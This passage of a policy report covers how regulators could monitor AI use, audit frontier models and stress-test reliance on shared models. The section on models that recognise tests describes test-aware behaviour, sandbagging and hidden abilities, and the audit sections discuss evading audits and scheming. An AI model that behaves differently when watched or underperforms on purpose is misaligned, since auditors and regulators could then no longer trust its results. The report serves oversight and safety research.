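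- **Fraud and disinformation:** cases involving deepfakes or false identities, and customers' complaints.

The indicators for supplier dependence are the most practical, because firms can take most of them from contracts and continuity plans. Those for market behaviour are much weaker, and the board concedes that no direct measure of how AI models interact is available yet. If 40 banks use the same model, they might all sell the same shares on the same day, or they might use it only to summarise meetings. A supervisor would need the type-of-use field to tell these cases apart.

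Banks also differ in how they classify an outside model they have modified. Some call it third-party AI and others call it their own. A firm could then reduce its reported dependence on third parties just by retraining a model slightly. Firms should report who trained the original model in their returns and leave the classification to the supervisor.

Simple questions seem to encourage firms to respond. One authority received a very high response rate to a voluntary survey, which it attributed to questions that firms with little to report could answer easily.

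### The EU's registers of technology suppliers

The EU has made a similar exercise compulsory. Firms under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) must keep a register of all their contracts for technology services from outside suppliers, according to *DORA* (2026), a notice from Luxembourg's financial supervisor, the CSSF. *Register of Information*, from the Dutch markets authority (AFM), explains that national supervisors collect the registers every year and pass them to three European authorities, which use them to decide which suppliers are critical to finance. The three authorities published their first list, with 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025).

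This is good evidence that a return can lead to action. By combining the banks' contracts, the authorities could find out which suppliers mattered most to the whole system, which no single bank could have known. They now oversee those suppliers at European level.

The registers took effort to get right. In 2026, the European Banking Authority added a data quality check, after which firms might have to resubmit their registers, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*. Belgium's markets authority asked only a limited number of companies for data that year (FSMA's *DORA Register of Information on third-party ICT service providers*). That saves small firms some work, but a supplier that serves many small firms and no large ones could be missing from the data.

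For AI, the main weakness of the registers is that they list contracts. A bank that downloads an open-weight model may have no contract to enter, and the Financial Stability Board notes that firms often use pre-trained models without a contract. When a bank buys accounting software that contains a model, its contract is with the software company, which may have obtained the model through other suppliers. Supervisors could partly address this by adding a column for the AI model inside each service.

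### What registers of government AI leave out

Governments' registers of their own AI systems show that such a list can differ greatly from actual use. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records covering 72 countries. It cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 governments used AI in at least one area, but only three required agencies to list their uses.

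Das and Guha sorted the registers' questions into 23 common fields and measured how often agencies had filled them in. The American inventory covered 21 of the fields, but on average agencies had completed only 54.9% of them. Argentina's register covered only five, and agencies had completed them all. Only the American inventory had a field for how people could appeal, and only the American and Dutch ones had fields for risks. Argentina's register is complete partly because it omits the difficult questions, so its completeness is not a good reason to ask firms for very little. A better approach is to ask a moderate number of questions and reject returns with blanks, while letting firms answer "none" or "unknown" where that is true.

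Das and Guha also compared national registers with international lists for the same countries. They examined 490 possible matches by hand and confirmed 81. The table covers the four countries where they compared the national register with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European list. The last column shows the result of applying the two-list formula for estimating unreported incidents.

| Country | National register | European list | On both | Implied total |
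|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | about 240 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | about 560 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | about 3,000 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | about 28,000 |

The Norwegian estimate is believable, but the Dutch one almost certainly isn't. The formula works only if both lists draw on the same population of systems, and these lists differ in what they include. In the Dutch register, 91% of records describe systems in operation, while 41% of those on the European list describe pilots. Das and Guha may also have missed some matches because the lists used different names or languages for the same system, which would inflate every estimate. A regulator that wants to match firms' returns with hosts' or suppliers' should therefore give each model and company a standard identification number from the start.

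These lists don't establish which systems officials use. Only about half of the records that gave a system's stage described one in operation, and a tool that officials use every day may not be listed at all. A regulator could measure how complete a register is by visiting a random sample of agencies or firms and recording every AI system in use there. If inspectors find 40 systems and the register contains 30 of them, the register covers roughly 75% of the systems that inspectors can detect.

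### Identifiers for agents

Websites could supply some of the evidence that deployers lack. Stein and colleagues recommend that agents carry identifiers, so that people and companies know when they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable for it. In one possible design, a deployer registers its agent and receives a secret cryptographic key. The agent signs each request with the key, and the website checks the signature against a public directory. If an agent places 400 false orders, the shop can find out within minutes which deployer to contact. Websites could also count visits from each registered agent, which would give the regulator another way to check the deployer's return.

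Somebody would have to pay for the directory, cancel stolen keys and persuade websites to check signatures. Privacy is a harder problem, because if an agent used the same identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records and track the person it works for. The agent could use a different identifier on each site, with only the directory's operator able to link them, but the operator would then hold very sensitive data.

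Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the identifier out, and the agent will look like a person using a browser. Websites could respond by blocking payments and other important actions unless visitors prove that they are human or prove whose agent they are. That would catch more agents, but it would also mean extra checks for everyone else.

### Customer checks by computing providers

A regulator could require companies that rent out computing power to check their largest customers, much as banks check new customers. The provider would verify who the customer is and who owns it, ask what the computing is for, and tell the regulator when the customer's use approaches a threshold.

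Training a frontier model takes so much computing that a provider could hardly overlook it. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for more than three months. But a customer could hide the size of the job by renting 10,000 chips from each of three providers. To prevent this, providers would have to report customers whose use is well below the threshold to a single body that adds up each customer's use across providers.

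The checks would take up providers' staff time and require customers to reveal business plans, and some customers might move to countries without such rules. Developers that own their data centres would not be covered unless they had to report on themselves. The checks also reveal much less about use than about training, because many open-weight models run on a single server and no provider could investigate every customer who rents one.

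### Usage statistics that protect privacy

Hosts could supply the best denominators because they already process the requests. A program would sort requests by industry and purpose, and the host would send the regulator only the totals for each category. Stein and colleagues point to a precedent in Britain, where the Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies. Under a 2017 law, the office can also compel businesses to answer its surveys.

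Totals can still reveal information about individuals. If a table shows one user in a small town asking about a rare disease, the neighbours may guess who it is. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding a random number to each total before the host releases it. If each user adds at most one to a total, random noise with a standard deviation of about 14 can guarantee that including or excluding any one person's data changes the probability of any published result by no more than about 11%. Noise of that size is negligible for a total of 100,000 but makes a total of 12 useless.

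The statistics would therefore show how many people use AI for tax advice, but not whether five people are using it to plan an attack. Hosts would need to search for such cases separately and report them as incidents. The sorting program will also make mistakes, and a regulator could estimate how often by having people with proper clearance label a sample. Companies also have a commercial objection, because figures for each industry could show competitors where the market has gaps, as Stein and colleagues note. Publishing only totals across all hosts would remove most of that concern. If application developers also file statistics, the regulator must avoid counting the same request twice.

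Regulators could still get some data on open-weight models, because cloud companies often host them and could file the same statistics as any other host. Models that run on private machines have no host to report on them, but a regulator could ask a random sample of businesses whether they run such models and how much, then scale up the answers. This survey would give a rough denominator for ordinary business use, but it would miss use by criminals, who would not answer it.

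## What can a capability audit establish?

A capability audit is an independent examination of what a model can do and whether the developer's claims about its abilities and safeguards are true. Regulators could not learn from even perfect usage figures what a model could do for someone determined to misuse it. Developers test for this themselves, but they choose which results to publish.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot break into a company's network without an expert's help, that a filter blocks requests to attempt it, and that a safety committee approved the release. Each claim needs a different kind of check. People call all of these checks audits, although they support different conclusions.

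### Abilities, safeguards and procedures

To check the claim about the model's ability, an auditor sets up a practice network and tries to get the model to break in. If the model succeeds, the claim is false. If it fails, the auditor has learned only that this team, with these tools and this much time, could not get it to succeed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a system could do.

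The auditor tests the filter by trying to get forbidden help from the model. One success proves that the filter can fail. If the auditor gets nothing after a month of trying, the filter has withstood attackers of roughly the auditor's skill, but a foreign intelligence service may be more skilled. Even a perfect filter protects only the product it is attached to, because anyone who steals the model can run it without the filter.

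To check the committee's approval, the auditor reads minutes and interviews staff. This can establish quite firmly that the committee met before the release and saw the test results, but a committee can follow its procedure and still make a bad decision. Good paperwork can also hide bad practice, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, an American credit bureau. In 2017 it had risk registers and incident policies, but it left a known software flaw unrepaired and attackers exploited it.

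Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures something, from verification, which confirms a specific claim. They found that outside assessors mostly did evaluation, partly because developers' claims were too vague to verify. An auditor can disprove a claim that a filter stops 99% of a stated set of attacks, but not a promise of "appropriate safeguards". A regulator could therefore make audits more useful just by requiring developers to make precise claims.

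### The steps of an audit

The auditor and the developer first agree on which systems and risks the audit will cover. A developer usually has many versions of a model, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for examining the best-behaved version and treating it as typical of the rest. They also want auditors to write down their questions and pass marks before testing, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The auditor should still be free to widen the scope if something unexpected turns up.

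The developer then gives the auditor access. It has to trust the auditor not to leak the model, and the auditor has to trust the developer not to train its next model on the test questions. A sealed computing environment can protect both the model and the questions. The group OpenMined has tried one with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems not in commercial use. Auditors can also plant distinctive strings of text in their questions. If a later model reproduces one, the developer has probably trained on the test.

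Auditors try to draw out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. A model may fail a task only because the tester gave it poor instructions, so auditors try better ones, add tools, and allow more time and more attempts. Suppose a model breaks into the practice network once in every 200 independent attempts, on average. An auditor who makes 100 attempts has a 61% chance of never seeing it succeed. With 1,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. A criminal group with enough computing power could make tens of thousands of attempts.

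Next, the auditor reviews the developer's own evidence. It can rerun a sample of the developer's tests, ask for the ones the developer left out, and compare written policies with logs and with what employees say. If the developer withholds something without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

The auditor shows the company the draft findings so that the company can correct factual errors, and records any objections it does not accept. The final report should state what the audit left out and how confident the auditor is. The public may get a redacted version, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full text. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has read an unredacted safety document and told the public whether the developer's redactions were reasonable.

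Audits only "produce information for others to act on", as Diakopoulos (2026) writes in *Auditing AI Behavior*. Somebody also has to notice when the findings are out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and its safety settings. A material change in those conditions would suspend the certificate until the auditor had looked again. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

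### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor with ordinary public access can test the product that customers use, including its filters, without the developer's permission. But when the model refuses a request, the auditor cannot tell whether it has the capability to help. The product may also change during the test. Evaluators have reported that some providers updated a model halfway through, or switched to a weaker version at busy times without notice.

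Fine-tuning access helps an auditor tell whether a model is unable to do a task or just refuses to. The auditor can train the refusals away, or ask for a "helpful-only" version that never had them, to find out what someone who stole the model could do with it. Fine-tuning can also expose an ability that the model has been hiding. If its score rises far more than a handful of training examples could explain, the model probably had the ability already. These tests are especially important before a developer publishes a model's parameters, because users can do the same training once they have them. OpenAI ran such tests on its open-weight model gpt-oss, and METR reviewed OpenAI's method using documents alone. METR could judge from these whether the method was sound, but it did not test the model itself.

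An auditor with access to a model's internals can read the text in which the model reasons before it answers, or measure the activity inside its network. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, another evaluator, limited access to the reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models so that Apollo could look for signs of scheming. An auditor may find a model reasoning about whether it is being tested, which its answers would never show. Finding nothing suspicious is weaker evidence than finding something, because the written reasoning may be incomplete and researchers can interpret only part of the activity inside a large model. Developers are reluctant to share internals because they are also the most attractive target for theft.

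Company records can reveal things that no test of a model could, such as a large training run that the developer never mentioned. Gomez and colleagues sort company information into four kinds:

- **Structural**, such as organisation charts and policies, which show what the company intends.
- **Procedural**, such as system documentation, from which an auditor can judge whether a control is well designed.
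- **Operational**, such as interviews and incident records, which show whether employees follow the procedure.
- **Technical**, such as logs, test results and the model itself, which show whether the control works.

An auditor who receives only policies and documentation can assess a control's design, but not whether it works in practice.

Most evaluators had far less access than this when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026. They typically had the same access as any customer, for a few weeks at most and sometimes for only a few days.

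### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits vary widely in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can trust a finding.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited assurance | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
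| AAL-2: moderate assurance | Months | Part of the model's internals; samples of training logs; computing records; safety documents; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of tests; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3: high assurance | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the hardware or the monitoring |
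| AAL-4: very high assurance | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A high assurance level means that the finding is reliable, not that the company is safe. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. At the lowest level, AAL-1, a typical conclusion would be that in three weeks the auditor "found no evidence" that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

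Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, before long, AAL-2 for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Several of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain business if governments adopted the scheme. But the group acknowledges that the audits these evaluators can do today would prove little.

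The most important boundary for a regulator is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving them, so their audits will not settle whether it is hiding what its internal models do.

Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher-level audits several million dollars a year. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a large developer in California and New York, a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2% of revenue. Finding qualified people may be harder than finding the money, because specialist evaluation organizations probably employed only a few hundred people in total, including about 15 to 20 at Apollo Research.

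### Auditors inside the company

Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers also set up an internal audit function, which is standard in banks and listed companies. Its staff work for the company and can in principle see everything, but they report to the board, separately from the people who build and release models.

Auditors would examine the models, the technical systems around them, and the way the company makes decisions. Findings about a model cost the most and go out of date fastest, because users keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about technical systems, such as access controls and monitoring, last longer, and findings about decision-making, such as who can overrule a safety committee, last longest. Reviewing decision-making once a year may therefore be enough, while automated checks could watch the technical systems continuously. If something unexpected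 happens, auditors can carry out a rapid review in six to eight weeks.

Employees who audit their own company know it well and can examine sensitive material without taking it outside, but outsiders may feel that the company is checking its own work. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and needs access to its secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British online bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

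Brundage and colleagues do not think internal audit is independent enough to provide credible assurance alone. Internal audit is still valuable to a regulator, because internal auditors may have examined models and incidents that no outsider has seen, and the regulator can ask for their reports to the board. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commit to making somebody responsible for checking how they manage systemic risk, and to reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body.

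### Government testing in Britain and the United States

Government institutes have had better access than most private evaluators. In some tests before release, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart saw models' written reasoning and internal documents. They found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, much more than its American counterpart. In both countries, developers take part voluntarily.

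In January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers to share safety test results with the US government. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the replacement, an order of 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release. According to Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026), developers can submit a model up to 30 days before release. The post also mentions a classified threshold. Outsiders could not check these details while the framework remained unpublished.

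Thirty days is enough for an AAL-1 audit but not for an AAL-2 audit, which takes months. The government might know more than a private auditor about, say, nuclear weapons, but it would still have little time to draw out a model's abilities or learn how the company uses the model internally.

The states and the EU also depend on a supply of good evaluators. The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law lists a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem among the things the state still needs. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to get independent outside evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors.

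### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. Its four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the accord was voluntary but "morally binding", and that federal legislation might follow. Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

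The accord had no dates until a meeting on 3 December. Stan lists what each company then promised:

| Promise | Due by |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that monitors the safety of models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public timetable for building technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
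| A compliance review by an independent committee of the board (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

All five commitments are voluntary, unlike the yearly audits that Illinois will require. The board committee commitment is the weakest, because the companies will only "aim" to hold the meeting.

The five commitments don't specify what the auditor may see, which standard it applies, or whether anyone outside the company will read the audit report. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm for three weeks of tests through public access, or by opening all its records to a team for a year. According to The Jerusalem Post, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor who checked only those controls would test safeguards and procedures, and might learn little about what the models can do.

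The internal team is an internal audit function only if it reports to the board and is separate from the people whose work it checks.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The White House statement has the companies "hire an external auditor", which implies that each will choose and pay its own. Most financial audits work this way, and the arrangement has failed badly there. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. These fees gave Andersen good reason to keep Enron happy, and it sometimes had to audit work that it had helped to design.

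Auditors of technology companies are among those asking for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both pieces come from people in the auditing business, who would gain from rules that their firms already meet. Their argument is still sound, because a company that can count any audit towards its promise has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

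A weak audit can also do harm. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer might use a good audit as evidence in court that it took reasonable care. If courts accepted a superficial audit as the same evidence, victims would find it harder to win compensation. The Center for Democracy and Technology likewise warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

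An auditor's fee should not depend on its findings, lead auditors should not own shares in the company they audit, and people who move between the auditor and the company should have to wait before working on an audit. Other professions also treat an auditor as dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. That limit is hard to apply in AI because there are so few clients. An auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories and earned the same amount from each would get 16.7% of its fees from each.

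The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR and RAND, has written a standard called AEF-1 that forbids fees that depend on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds large gaps in the standard. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating a better-paid job at a company while deciding whether its model is safe. The forum's donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. But strict rules would exclude many of the few people able to do the work, because many AI experts have worked for the leading developers or own shares in them. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose that recent employees could do narrow technical jobs on an audit but not lead it.

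An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may lose access to the developer's next model, a problem that Bak-Coleman also raises and that disclosure doesn't solve. To remove that threat, somebody other than the developer has to choose the auditor, and the auditor needs a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. The money could come from a levy on developers, a fund run by a regulator, or insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on which would work best, but almost any of them would be better than letting each company choose an auditor that hopes for more of its business.

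### Models that recognise a test

An independent auditor with good access can still get a wrong answer if the model behaves differently during tests. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2% of its ordinary tasks, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. An auditor who runs 500 tests should expect one violation, and will probably conclude that the violation rate is about 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate.

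The best reply is to examine records of real work. In 500 randomly chosen records of ordinary tasks, the auditor should expect ten violations. A gap that large between similar tasks would suggest that the tests are misleading, even if nobody knew why. The auditor has to choose the records itself and protect any personal data in them. It can also open ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer, so that the developer cannot give it special treatment. Brundage and colleagues note that researchers may need legal protection for this, because such tests can violate a company's terms of use.

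Sampling cannot replace tests for rare and extreme dangers, since the records may contain no request for help with a biological weapon. In such tests, a model might deliberately do badly, or "sandbag", to avoid triggering a safety rule. Fine-tuning, access to the model's internals, and usage data can all help detect sandbagging. For example, if a model fails an auditor's programming tests but completes harder jobs for customers every day, the auditor should not trust the test results.

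### New tools after the audit

A developer can make a model more dangerous without retraining it, for example by connecting it to a new tool or relaxing a filter. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit's findings could be three releases old before the next audit.

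Auditors can repeat the relevant tests whenever the developer changes a model's tools, permissions or safeguards. They can also check for unreported changes. A project called stampr-AI does this by sending a model queries and comparing the answers with an earlier "fingerprint". These checks are cheap enough to run all the time, and a mismatch would be a reason for the auditor to return.

Auditors can also build in a margin by testing the model with better tools than the product currently has. METR did something similar when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected how capable OpenAI's models would soon become, relying partly on what the company had privately told it about its plans. A finding that allows for six months of progress will stay valid longer than one that covers only the current product. But the auditor has to guess which tools will appear, and a deployer may connect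 one that neither the auditor nor the developer expected.

### One model, thousands of deployments

Even a thorough audit of a model does not cover the decisions of the firms that use it. If 10,000 firms use the model, some will let it send payments without approval, and others will turn off a safeguard because it annoys customers. Brundage and colleagues deliberately limit their proposal to developers, reasoning that an improvement there benefits everybody who builds on the model. They expect separate, industry-specific checks to cover the firms that use it.

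With 10,000 deployments to oversee, a supervisor can inspect only a random sample. If it visits 60 firms unannounced and finds a human check on payments at all of them, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the firms, or 500, lack one. Lowering that limit to 1%, or 100 firms, would take about 300 visits with the same result. The supervisor also needs a list of deployments to sample from, which it could compile from firms' returns and hosts' customer records.

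No number of such visits would reveal the danger that firms create together by relying on the same model, as the ten pharmacies do. Brundage and colleagues exclude such risks from their design, including society's greater vulnerability to power cuts as it comes to rely on AI. Usage data can at least help a supervisor decide which models to audit most deeply. If two models are equally capable, the one that runs the ordering systems of 5,000 pharmacies should get the months-long audit before the one that a few hundred people use to edit photographs.

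## How can a regulator test for AI failures that have not happened yet?

A supervisor can learn some of what an AI failure would do by assuming that it has happened and working through the consequences. For example, if the model behind 5,000 pharmacies' ordering systems stopped working, the effect on patients would depend on how the pharmacies, their wholesalers and the health authorities responded, and on whether their plans conflicted, which an audit of the model would not show.

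Scenario analysis means working out how a specified event would affect firms or a system. A stress test is a scenario analysis in which the event is severe and the supervisor measures whether firms or the system can withstand it. In a reverse stress test, the supervisor starts from a system failure and works back to its possible causes. Supervisors can also rehearse a crisis with the people who would have to manage it, or run simulations in which AI agents make the decisions.

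| Method | Inputs | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Several plausible futures; data on who uses which AI | Trace the effects of each future through firms and markets | A range of outcomes, and the facts that matter most to them |
| Stress test | A severe event; a limit on acceptable harm; firms' data | Firms calculate their losses or lost services, and the supervisor adds them up | Whether firms and the system stay within the limit |
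| Reverse stress test | A defined system failure; a map of suppliers and fallbacks | Search for the smallest set of faults that would cause the failure | The combinations of faults to prevent |
| Crisis exercise | A script; the people who would respond; their real plans | Reveal events one at a time and record what people decide | Delays, unclear authority and plans that conflict |
| Simulation with AI agents | Models, their instructions and an artificial market or other setting | Run many agents repeatedly, changing one condition at a time | Patterns of joint behaviour and the conditions that produce them |

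A stress test of a whole system usually needs more than one round, because each firm first answers as if the others will carry on as normal. For example, ten banks may all plan to raise cash by selling the same bonds. The supervisor can add up their plans, estimate how far the price would fall, and ask the banks what they would do at the new price.

### Why history is a poor source of scenarios

Bank supervisors can base a scenario on a past recession or property crash, but AI supervisors have much less history to use. If a group of firms has shared a model for 1,000 days without a joint failure, the 3/*n* rule puts the upper limit on the daily chance of one at 0.3%, or about one a year. The developer will also have replaced the model several times in that time, so the quiet period may be weak evidence about the current version.

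*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to impose the event instead. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, model a large group of agents built on one foundation model, so a fault in the foundation model affects them all. They represent a bad software update as a shock to every agent at a time set outside their theoretical model.

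A supervisor can design a stress test in the same way. The test can assume that the update went out at nine o'clock this morning, so the supervisor does not have to estimate how often such updates occur, which would be difficult anyway. Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are only illustrative, and they describe fitting the model to real deployment data as the central open problem.

Past accidents are an even worse guide to deliberate attacks. As Nagaraj and Lee point out, an attacker chooses what would otherwise be left to chance, and a model that many firms share is an attractive target. The regulator should therefore set the scenario's attack at the worst moment, such as the day most salaries are paid.

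They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, and that the only way to do so is to reduce dependence on a single model beforehand. This conclusion relies on their assumption that no review can intercept an irreversible action. But a bank that holds large payments for an hour before releasing them can still stop some of the damage. A good scenario should therefore include at least one action that nobody can undo and others that a quick response could reverse.

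Another problem with using language models to simulate past events is that their training data includes accounts of those events. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models reproduced exact past values of share indices, even when researchers had instructed them not to. An agent trading through a replay of the 2008 financial crisis may already have information about which banks will fail. Using an invented crisis largely avoids this problem.

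### A reverse stress test of a payment system

In a hypothetical country, firms using AI model A to screen their transactions carry 35% of all payments. Firms using model B carry 25%, firms using model C carry 20%, and firms using no outside model carry the remaining 20%. The supervisor defines a system failure as a day on which more than half of payments stop. It assumes at first that a firm cannot process any payments without its model.

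The supervisor then works through the possible failures. The middle column uses the supplier map the firms filed. The last column shows what changes if B turns out to be model A, resold by another company under its own brand.

| What fails | Payments stopped, map as filed | Payments stopped if B is resold A |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 35% | 60% |
| B's supplier only | 25% | 25% |
| Model C | 20% | 20% |
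| Model A and B's supplier | 60% | 60% |
| Models A and C | 55% | 80% |
| B's supplier and model C | 45% | 45% |

On the map as filed, a system failure takes two faults, one of which must be A. On the corrected map, A alone is enough. The firms reported every percentage correctly, but the filed map did not name the company behind B.

If each model fails independently on 1% of days, that one missing entry raises the expected frequency of system failure from about once in 14 years to three or four times a year. Even without these probabilities, the supervisor can see that one fault now causes a system failure that previously required two.

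The supervisor can also use the test to decide which gaps in its data to fill first. Suppose firms with 10% of payments used a supplier whose underlying model was unknown. In the worst case that model would also be A, and A's failure would then stop 45% of payments. That would not cross the line by itself, but the same gap for B or C would, so the supervisor should ask about those suppliers first.

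The supervisor then works further back and lists what could stop A for a day. The cause could be a faulty update, a cyberattack, the developer withdrawing the model because it had become dangerous, or a regulator ordering the developer to withdraw it. A supervisor that might order a withdrawal should know in advance what else would stop as a result.

Finally, the supervisor drops the assumption that firms have no fallback. On the corrected map, firms that depend on A would have to keep at least a sixth of their payments running, using a fallback that does not rely on A, to reduce the loss from 60% to 50%. This gives the supervisor a specific target for those firms.

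### Rehearsing with the people who would respond

Calculations like these rely on firms' plans without testing them. A crisis exercise can show whether the plans work when several firms use them at once, and such exercises are just as useful outside finance.

A health authority could test how ten pharmacies would cope if the AI model they all use to order medicines failed. Each pharmacy orders 300 items a day and plans to telephone the same wholesaler if the model is unavailable. The wholesaler has five clerks who can each take 12 items an hour, or 480 items between them in an eight-hour day. That is enough for one pharmacy, but only 16% of the 3,000 items that all ten need.

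The organisers reveal the crisis in stages. At eight in the morning, orders stop going through. By nine, nobody can reach the wholesaler. At eleven, a hospital asks for the insulin that two of the pharmacies are also trying to buy. At three in the afternoon, the model comes back online and resends every failed order, including those staff have already placed by phone.

Observers record how long it takes anyone to realise that the pharmacies share a supplier, who decides where the insulin goes, and whether anyone catches the duplicate orders. Afterwards, the authority should have a list of repairs, each with a person responsible and a date for checking it. One repair might be a shared list of urgent medicines that the clerks handle first.

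An exercise is useful only if someone acts on its findings. In October 2016, the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and found that its plans could not cope with a severe one. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the government had still not carried out many of the exercise's recommendations.

### What the Bank of England has decided

The Bank of England has gone further than most supervisors in planning tests for AI. A parliamentary committee had accused it of a "wait and see" approach and recommended AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) but agreed that such tests are valuable. She wrote in April that the Bank was already analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy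 and markets, and was working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests.

The main operational test is the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, or CORST. Large firms take part voluntarily and in rotation. In earlier rounds, firms modelled a hypothetical disruption, supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page. The 2022 round dealt with corrupted data in a retail payments scheme. It showed that firms should plan both to find another way to deliver a missed payment and to soften its effects, for example by giving the customer credit. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee then revised its limit on tolerable disruption to payments.

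The 2024 round covered services that financial firms provide to each other. One of its lessons was the need to understand what disconnecting from shared market infrastructure involves. This applies to AI because cutting off a compromised agent may also cut off the service it provides.

The current round began in April 2026. Its scenario is the failure of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers, and the Bank will publish findings in summer 2027. The Bank has also decided to include a frontier AI scenario in the 2027 test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will cover how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore services. A separate exercise in December 2026 is meant to show how well financial authorities coordinate when several frontier AI incidents happen at once.

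These plans respond to risks that the Bank thinks are growing. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that shared technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected, and that recent incidents show how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter reports that 88% of firms surveyed by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

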